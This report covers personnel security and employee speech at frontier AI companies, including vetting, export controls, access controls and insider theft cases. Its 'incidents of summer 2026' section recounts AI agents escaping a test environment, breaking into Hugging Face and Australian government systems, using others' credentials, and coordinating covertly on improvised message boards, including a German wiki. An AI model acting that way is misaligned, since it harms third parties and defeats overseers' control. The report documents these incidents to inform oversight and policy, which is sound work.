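# Personnel security and employee speech protections in AI companies

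## What AI companies keep secret, and why their staff's speech matters

Personnel security covers whom an organisation hires, what it lets its staff access, and what it does when it suspects one of them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes its purpose as making sure that people with access are, and remain, trustworthy. Employee speech protections are the laws, contracts and company policies that let workers report or criticise something without losing their jobs over it. At companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the two conflict because the same people hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want and are often the first to see a danger that the public would want to know about.

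### What a developer protects

An AI developer's secrets fall into seven rough groups, which differ considerably in who is harmed by a leak and who is harmed by silence.

| Secret | Who suffers if it gets out | Who suffers if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company, which loses its investment; the public, if the new holder runs the model without safeguards | Almost nobody, apart from researchers who would like to study the model |
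| Algorithmic secrets | The company, whose rivals catch up for free | Other developers, where the method makes models safer |
| Infrastructure design | The company and its customers, since a plan of the defences helps an attacker | Outsiders who depend on the company's containment and cannot check it |
| Unreleased plans | The company and its investors | Users, workers and regulators who would have objected or prepared |
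| Customer data | The customers | Rarely anyone; now and then the victim of a crime that the data would reveal |
| Incident records | The company, in reputation and in court; any third party whose weak spots the record describes | The organisations that the incident hit, and others open to the same thing |
| Safety findings | The company's sales; the public, if the finding doubles as a recipe for misuse | Anyone who relies on the model behaving as the company describes |

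Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of everything it has spent on data, methods and computing. Training two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, reportedly cost $78 million and nearly $200 million respectively. A thief could have run a stolen copy for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with no monitoring.

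Yet the weights are in one respect easier to guard than algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building and training models. The weights take up terabytes, so a company can watch for a copy of that size leaving its network, and most staff who work with them never need to read them out in full. RAND gives a model's architecture, the structure it has before training begins, as an example of an algorithmic secret. It is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many engineers must know it to do their work. Technical controls can't stop them from remembering it, so a company has to rely on contracts, loyalty and need-to-know, the rule that a person gets only the information their current task requires.

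Employees can probably give any warning without disclosing model weights. Infrastructure design is a harder case, because an outsider judging whether a company isolates its models needs much of the same information that an attacker would want. Secrecy about security can also hurt people outside the company. When OpenAI (2026) found that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in another firm's software, it told the vendor, which was in the interest of every other user of that software.

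The case for silence is strongest for customer data, because the information belongs to someone else and an employee worried about how a model treats its users can usually describe the pattern without revealing a conversation. Unreleased plans are ordinary trade secrets unless the employee objects to the plan itself, such as a decision to skip a test to keep a launch date.

Secrecy harms outsiders most when it covers safety findings and incident records. For example, OpenAI's own evaluations of its Astra model showed that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. OpenAI published that result. If it hadn't, evaluators and customers who relied on reading the reasoning would have been badly misled, and nobody outside the company would have known there was a result to ask for.

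### The incidents of summer 2026

Incident records became a public issue in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, taking long series of actions through software tools without a person directing each one. They got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and between July 8 and July 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

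Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It told law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing whose AI agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had an internal alert on July 19, found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and admitted this publicly on July 21.

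OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days on the premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI limited their investigation to events from July 7 to July 13. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

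OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and disclosed that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone silenced the team, but its observation did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

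In a second case, which looks less innocent, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as another message board for roughly two months, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI did not tell the public until Reuters broke the story. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover executives. In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated Hugging Face as a security breach, which has a standard disclosure procedure, but had considered the wiki another example of a kind of unintended model behaviour it had already described. OpenAI may well have seen it that way, but according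 to Nolan, no US law required it to disclose either incident, so what the public heard depended on how the company classified them.

In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August but did not tell Australian officials until September 10, when it emailed a generic government inbox, according to the prime minister's account in Smalley and Greig (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The company apologised and said it had wanted to investigate first so that it could give a full account. It found no sign that the agents had reached patient records. A week after the prime minister made the breach public, OpenAI told officials in New South Wales about another, also thought to date from June, according to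 ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

In late July, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" beyond Hugging Face in which its models used other people's credentials. By the start of October, it had notified more than a hundred organisations of various kinds of unwanted agent activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Anthropic also revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three entities, which it has not named. In all these cases, employees were the people who could have told the victims sooner, but the records they would have needed were confidential.

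### Four kinds of insider

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Here, insider risk means the chance that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, whether intentionally, under pressure or through carelessness. It helps to distinguish four kinds of people.

A thief takes weights or methods for money, for a new employer or for their own company. A recruited or coerced person acts for somebody else, and Martin and Mercer think those working for a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, can do the most damage. A careless person leaves a laptop on a train or pastes source code into the wrong window. A person acting from conscience discloses information because they believe others are in danger.

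Official definitions of insider risk do not separate the fourth person from the rest. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects the definitions that US agencies use and notes that none requires malice. An insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and even while believing that the act is righteous. The paper's examples of past insiders include both Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed secrets to an adversary state, and Chelsea Manning, who sent classified files to online news outlets. Grouping them makes sense for someone whose task is to limit damage, since a document is just as exposed whatever the sender's motive, but it is no help in deciding what to do with the sender.

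Martin and Mercer also list characteristics on which insiders differ, including whether they act deliberately, whether an outsider directs them, and how far they hide what they do. The first distinguishes careless people from the others. But a thief and a conscientious discloser can match on every characteristic, since both act deliberately and on their own initiative, and both may hide what they do, the thief to avoid prison and the discloser to keep a job. They differ in purpose, which an access log does not record. The recipient is better evidence of purpose, though not conclusive, because a foreign intelligence service can pose as a journalist or a charity, and the employee it deceives may sincerely believe that they are giving a warning.

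Whether a safety warning is true and whether the sender had permission to share it are separate questions. Suppose a researcher sends an incident summary to an outside safety group. The company sees a confidential file go to a group it did not approve, whose computers it does not control and which it cannot force to keep the file secret. The file may also show how the company's systems fit together, since a useful incident record has to describe what failed. The researcher sees a file with the sensitive parts carefully removed, and a group whose job is to assess such dangers and which the company may have invited in a month earlier. Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI and its former staff disagreed in this way after the company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over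 AI risks* (2026) reported that one of the three replied that talking to METR was his job.

### The two errors

A company's procedure for handling staff and secrets can fail to stop a theft, or it can silence a true warning. If the company tightens the procedure without better evidence, it will miss fewer thefts but silence more true warnings.

Because thieves are rare, even a very good monitoring system can flag far more innocent employees than thieves. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and its system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five thieves and about fifty people who have stolen nothing. A few of the fifty may have been copying documents because something worried them. Their colleagues will notice what happened to them, and some will decide not to write a memo about their own concerns. This is called a chilling effect,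 when people stay silent because they fear punishment, whether or not the punishment would be lawful.

Companies have a better case for strict rules than their critics tend to allow, because a theft of model weights cannot be undone. RAND counted at least one instance, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irretrievably. If a future model is dangerous in the wrong hands, its theft would hurt the public as well as shareholders. The employees' case is that even a well-meaning company will undercount the harm from warnings that nobody gave, because that harm falls mostly on outsiders and the missing warnings leave no record. A theft, by contrast, hurts the company, which will spend money to prevent the next one.

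How many staff warnings a company loses in exchange for security depends heavily on what it keeps secret. Tightly controlling who can copy the model weights prevents almost no warnings. But restricting who can read and discuss incident records probably stops few thieves, and it limits the people who have something to report.

### Why a private employer may punish speech

At-will employment is the default in every US state except Montana. Either party may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids the reason. Forbidden reasons include race, sex and retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law protects because of its content and recipient. Outside those exceptions, a company that suspects an employee of a leak can fire them without proving it, on the grounds that it has lost trust in them. An employee who thinks this is a pretext, a stated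 reason that hides the real one, generally has to show that the real reason was unlawful. A security team can fairly argue that it cannot leave a suspect with access to the model weights while it gathers proof that would hold up in court, but the same freedom lets a company fire a critic and cite lost trust as the reason.

The First Amendment does not stop private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from punishing employees for what they say. Its text restricts only Congress, and courts apply the same limit to the states and the rest of government. Scientists at federal laboratories therefore have some constitutional protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern, though not when they speak as part of their official duties. Scientists at private companies have similar protection against their employers only if a state grants it by statute, as Connecticut has. Private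 employers can also use contracts to keep staff silent. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company.

The First Amendment restrains the government from punishing speakers. A safety researcher who publishes her opinion that her company is reckless has little to fear from a prosecutor, but she may lose her job.

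## Hiring and vetting staff

Vetting is a company's first chance to stop a thief, before that person has access to anything. It means checking that applicants are who they claim to be and looking for anything that might lead them to misuse what the job will show them. Its effect is limited because most insiders mean no harm when they take the job. Martin and Mercer report that the majority of known insiders became active only after joining. They also warn that much of personnel security rests on custom and has little evidence behind it, so nobody knows how many thefts a given check prevents.

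In early 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets from Google, where he had worked since 2019. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files in May 2022, shortly before a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. Because the uploads began years after he was hired, even a perfect background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing.

### What each check can find

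Vetting usually begins with checks of identity documents, the right to work, degrees and past jobs. These checks catch impostors, who are a problem for companies that hire remotely. According to US prosecutors, the people behind one scheme used stolen American identities to place North Korean IT workers at more than 300 companies. But the checks don't reveal whether an engineer with genuine credentials plans to sell what she learns.

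References can show how someone behaved once a previous employer trusted them. A former manager may know that an applicant faked results or took files when they left. But many US employers confirm only job titles and dates because they fear a defamation suit. AI companies need to read bad references carefully, because a manager may describe a person who kept raising safety concerns as disloyal. A recruiter who doesn't ask what the disagreement was about may turn away someone who would have reported a danger.

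Companies ask applicants to declare second jobs, start-ups, investments in rivals and relatives employed by rivals, so that they can identify conflicts of interest. Employers can find some omissions in company registers, but the check depends mostly on the applicant's honesty, and payments from abroad are especially hard to find. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies resist economic espionage, said that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. He said that Chinese talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more. He proposed a public register in which organisations would have to disclose support from certain foreign states, including key employees' membership of such programmes.

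Credit reports show debts and bankruptcies, which can suggest that someone is open to a bribe. But most people in debt never steal anything, and a well-paid researcher may steal out of ambition. Ding, for example, pitched Google's designs to investors as his own company's advantage. California lets employers obtain credit reports only for certain kinds of jobs, including those with access to trade secrets.

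Questions about relatives abroad, foreign property and regular travel help a company judge whether and how a foreign government could pressure an applicant. The answers don't show whether anyone will try or how the applicant would respond.

Since debts, loyalties and family circumstances change, a company can repeat all these checks every few years, or whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job. Repeat checks might have exposed Ding, who by mid-2023 had founded a company in China while still employed by Google. A search of Chinese company records could have found the company.

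### How a security clearance differs

A security clearance is a federal agency's decision that a person may see classified information. A private company cannot grant one, and it can request one only for staff whose work requires classified material, so it cannot use clearances simply to have the government vet its employees.

| | Government clearance | Private vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency | The employer |
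| Who is eligible | US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions for foreigners | Anyone the company wants to hire |
| What investigators can see | A detailed questionnaire, government and police records, interviews with colleagues and neighbours | What the applicant volunteers, references, public records, reports from commercial firms |
| What a lie can lead to | Prosecution for a federal crime | Loss of the job |
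| Lie detectors | Some agencies require a test | Federal law bans nearly all private employers from testing applicants |
| After approval | The government keeps checking criminal, financial and other records | The company repeats whatever checks the law and the employee's consent allow |

Government security clearances are far more thorough than anything a company can do alone, but they can fail. Robert Hanssen and Chelsea Manning both held clearances. Clearances also suit AI companies badly, because many of the researchers a company most needs to vet are foreign citizens, and because a clearance governs access to government secrets, not to a company's model weights.

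Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI developers adapt SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for deciding who gets a security clearance, for their most sensitive jobs. The guidelines cover foreign influence, foreign preference, financial vulnerability and psychological conditions, among other things. A company would be wise to leave out psychological conditions, because federal disability law bars employers from asking about them before making a job offer.

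### Consent, notice and discrimination

US employers may look into an applicant's background, but they usually have to tell the applicant. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who buys a background report from an outside firm must first notify the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy so they can point out mistakes. In California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also requires the employer to describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, and lets the applicant request a copy of the report whatever the hiring decision.

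Lyons argues that the California law in effect prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. He wants Congress to override it. He has a point, since a real agent who reads the report learns what the investigators know and what they missed. But a wrong report can end a career, and applicants can't correct errors in a report they haven't seen. Errors are particularly likely for people with common Chinese names, because an investigator can easily confuse them with somebody else. Overriding the California law also wouldn't achieve Lyons's aim, because the federal act would still entitle a rejected applicant to a copy of the report.

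Discrimination law limits how a company may use applicants' answers to vetting questions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin, the country a person or their ancestors came from. Rejecting applicants for being ethnically Chinese would break this law, even if the company did it to prevent espionage, and would exclude many Americans.

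The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to reject US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they put off applying for citizenship, and people on temporary work visas do not have it. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not cover citizenship as such, but visa holders can still sue under it if a company rejects them for their national origin.

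### Deemed exports

Export law, by contrast, gives companies a reason to consider a person's nationality. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export, even within a single US office. The regulations treat this release, known as a deemed export, as an export to the person's country of nationality, so an employer may need a licence to show a Chinese engineer a design that it could freely show a British one.

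Getting a licence is slow. Just Security explains that each application covers a single person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions exist for some technology and for nationals of partner countries, but none covers Chinese nationals. Weapons technology falls under separate, stricter rules, under which the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

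Companies that handle export-controlled technology write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in the plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

Under the export rules, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as "foreign persons". The Immigration and Nationality Act protects much the same people. An employer who reserves a job for citizens "because of export law" therefore usually has no excuse for the discrimination, since export law does not require it.

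General Motors combined its export check with its check of new employees' right to work, and it required newly hired permanent residents to produce a valid foreign passport before they could start. Permanent residents don't need one to work in the United States, and some don't have one. In 2023 the company settled with the Justice Department and agreed to pay $365,000. Honda Aircraft had paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that excluded non-citizens, also because it had misread export rules.

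These sums are tiny for a large company, whereas a wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A cautious lawyer may well conclude that turning away too many foreign applicants is safer than risking a violation.

It is less clear when using an AI model counts as a deemed export. The rule dates from a time of blueprints and source code, which an employee either sees or doesn't, whereas people can use a model without seeing its weights or code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that access to a capability is what crosses the border, and that lawyers still dispute whether existing law covers this. Just Security adds that a model's answer can be controlled information even if the model isn't. Someone testing whether an unreleased model will help build a biological weapon might therefore receive controlled information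 if it does. Just Security concludes that companies should log what staff ask internal models and how the models answer, and may have to keep some employees, particularly Chinese nationals, out of certain weapons tests. Excluding them would harm safety as well as the employees, because fewer people would be able to warn others about the results.

### The dispute of 2026

Political pressure over foreign staff grew through the spring. On April 29, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nine AI companies a letter asking how each vets its staff, how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of those can access model weights, and which roles are closed to them (reproduced in Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). None of the companies appears to have published a reply. The question about closed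 roles was awkward because a Chinese national may also be a permanent resident of the United States, and a company that said it barred such people from a job might have been admitting to illegal discrimination.

Administration officials also raised the idea of barring foreign employees at US developers from using frontier models, the most capable ones, according to Just Security, citing The Information. The industry objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June did not include the ban.

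In early June, the Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting. This help is voluntary for both the government and the companies, and it does not give anyone a security clearance.

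A week later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which cut off all of the company's foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

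The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Several senators pointed out in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might exploit the models, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael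 says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The accounts differ, but neither side accused any Anthropic employee of leaking or stealing anything. The company's foreign researchers lost access because of a dispute over what customers could do with the product.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with a list of outside organisations and their foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In the meantime, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* had advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users. A company that follows this advice carelessly could repeat General Motors' mistake.

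### Nationality or role

Those who favour excluding Chinese nationals argue that a spotless record does not protect anyone from coercion. Lyons points out that Chinese citizens face prison under a 2017 law if they refuse to help their government's intelligence work, and that the state also uses family pressure and bans on leaving the country. In a January 2026 letter quoted by The Washington Times (2026), senators likewise wrote that the Chinese government could compel Chinese scientists at US national laboratories to hand over what they had learned, and that vetting them all could overwhelm the US government's screeners. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

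The coercion argument is serious, but it supports a rule about family and financial ties better than a rule about nationality. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is open to much the same pressure as a Chinese national. A ban on Chinese nationals would also miss people who sell secrets for money. In Lyons's first example of Chinese espionage, the 2011 theft of wind turbine software from American Superconductor, the employee who sold the software was a Serbian engineer working in Austria.

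A ban would also seriously hurt the companies. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 of the researchers it named were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Nobody knows how many such researchers would leave if they lost access to the best models, but a researcher without access to the model her colleagues are working on can't do much of her job. China is trying to recruit these researchers. Even Lyons, who wants much tougher laws, calls America's ability to attract foreign talent, including Chinese talent, one of its most decisive advantages.

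Just Security proposes that companies vet staff according to what their role gives them access to. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests for dangerous capabilities would face questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who can move raw model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something closer to a security clearance, followed by continuous checks.

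This is the better approach, though it would be less neutral in practice than it sounds. Just Security takes its questions from the export rules for weapons technology, which count continuing contact with a country's nationals as a warning sign. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week would meet that criterion, and many Chinese nationals might fail at the top level. But the burden would fall on far fewer jobs, the company would judge each person individually, and the same questions might also flag an American with an undeclared business in Shenzhen.

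Government help under NSPM-11 could make such vetting more accurate, because intelligence agencies know things about talent programmes and front companies that employers cannot find out. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would address Lyons's worry about showing reports to suspects, but the employee would be unable to answer the allegation and the company would have little basis for questioning it. Companies in open conflict with the administration might also hesitate to give it that kind of influence over their staff.

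As of December 2026, no general federal rule bars foreign nationals from working on frontier models. The Commerce Department's latest major export rule, which took effect on November 19, covers remote access to advanced chips and the design and manufacture of semiconductors, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department could still send another letter like the one of June 12. The deadline for vetting partnerships passed on October 3, and it is unclear whether any company has received help. In October, Michael called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and cited past limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology as precedent.

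Immigration law gives the government another means of pressure. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic told prospective investors in the autumn that its public positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". US authorities had approved 219 of its workers since fiscal year 2021 for H-1B visas, which tie skilled foreigners to an employer. H-1B workers who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period. Employees on these visas who are thinking of reporting a danger therefore have to consider that they could lose their right to stay as well as their job.

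## Limiting and monitoring what staff can reach

Most known insiders turned against their employers only after joining, so a company also has to limit each employee's access and detect when someone takes material. The same controls affect which employees see evidence of a danger and whether the company can watch them collect it.

### From a file's creation to an employee's last day

A company must decide which files are sensitive before it can restrict them, so whoever creates a document gives it a label, such as "internal" or "restricted", which determines who may open it and whether it may leave the network. Staff stop taking the "restricted" label seriously if they put it on everything, and software that checks for the label will let through a file that someone forgot to label.

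Under need-to-know access, an engineer who makes chips run faster gets the chip designs but not the results of bioweapons tests. Companies have a less restrictive option for model weights. RAND recommends that staff work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, which still lets researchers study the model.

Some access is too dangerous to leave to one person's judgement. Someone who wants to move raw weights has to give a reason, and a colleague has to approve the request before the system grants access, preferably for only a few hours. A thief then has to recruit or deceive a second person, although it may not be hard to deceive a colleague who approves dozens of requests a day.

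Restrictions on devices and rooms block routes that file permissions don't cover, such as memory sticks and phone cameras. A company can allow only approved programs on work laptops and ban phones from the rooms that hold the most sensitive machines. RAND also suggests hardware limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. At one megabyte per second, a five-terabyte model would take about 58 days to copy. The limit wouldn't protect algorithmic secrets, which can be as short as a few lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*.

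Logs record who opened, copied or sent which file. They don't block these actions, but software can check the logs against rules and raise an alarm, for instance when someone uploads files to a private account. Companies can also plant decoy files that nobody has a work reason to open. RAND recommends decoys as one defence against insiders.

Employees who change teams often keep their old permissions, and after a few moves they may have far more access than anyone intended. The usual remedy is to make permissions expire unless a manager renews them. When someone leaves, the company has to close their accounts, cancel their badge, collect their laptop and revoke any passwords or digital keys they could use from outside. It should also check what they copied in their last weeks, because people about to join a rival have the most obvious reason to take something.

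### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND sorted security measures into five levels according to the attackers each level should stop. It based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and AI company staff.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about personnel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nothing designed to stop insiders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular security training, drills to find staff who ignore the rules, strict rules for remote work; still not designed to stop insiders |
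| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | A programme for detecting insider threats, fewer people with access to the weights, a way for staff to report security risks |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | A more advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, a ban on unauthorised devices |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access to the weights, routine device inspections, personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material |

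RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable, and thought reaching it would require further technical development and probably help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two, especially about measures that would slow research. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should be able to reach the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

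Thiergart, who co-leads a group trying to make level 5 achievable, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Her estimate was informal because companies do not publish their level. If she was right, many were only beginning to build defences against their own staff.

### What the companies say they do

OpenAI said in 2024 that staff who want to reach storage containing model weights need approval from more than one person, and that the permission expires after a set time. The company also said it restricts network traffic out of its research environment.

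In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model. They included two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of approved programs for staff computers and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. However, its policy at the time did not require these protections to stop "sophisticated insiders", from whom a company has most reason to fear theft. It used this term for people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request more access.

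Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends stronger security for more dangerous models. The 2025 versions recommended roughly level 2 for models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Outsiders can't tell from these recommendations what security Google has actually put in place.

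All these descriptions are at least a year old, and the companies have since built far more capable models, so their controls have probably changed. The descriptions also leave out details that employees might most want to know, such as how often each company searches staff messages and who can order a search.

### Google and Linwei Ding

Google had many of these controls when Linwei Ding stole its files. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes badge readers, cameras, logs of file transfers and software that compared where an employee logged in with where they had used their badge. Google restricted the files to staff whose duties related to them, but this included Ding, because he wrote software that helped chips run AI workloads efficiently.

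Ding took more than 500 files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Google's system for detecting data transfers did not stop him. He copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes into new documents and uploaded those to a personal account, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this from May 2022 to May 2023. Later, while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

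In December 2023, Google noticed Ding uploading more files, and an investigator questioned him. He said he wanted evidence of the work he had done, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. It then locked his laptop, searched his earlier network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and the FBI carried out a search on January 6. Google's records had contained evidence of the theft for months, but nobody seems to have searched them thoroughly while Ding's explanation sounded plausible.

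Ding's lawyers argued at trial that Google's controls were too weak for the files to count as trade secrets. US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defence said that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, but the argument still gives companies a legal reason to restrict more files than they otherwise would, including files that would interest a safety researcher on another team.

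In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but overturned his economic espionage convictions, which required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes the judge as finding "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to hope to profit from his conduct. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count, so companies can't rely on long sentences to deter theft.

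The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up, the incubator that backed it and three related firms.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files about Grok from his work laptop to a personal account on July 25, 2025. That day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, August 1, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

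xAI found the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that it used to detect and prevent exactly this sort of theft. The software had recorded the transfer but evidently had not stopped it, and nobody acted on the record for 17 days. Had anyone checked Li's recent transfers when he resigned, xAI could have confronted him while he still worked there. Instead it relied on his signature, much as Google had relied on Ding's. The breadth of his access made this worse, since his job covered components throughout xAI's technology.

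In a lawsuit, xAI alleges that Li admitted in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files. xAI says he also admitted deleting logs and renaming files to hide it. According to the company, he agreed to let it examine his accounts, but he had changed the password of the most important one and claimed not to remember the new one.

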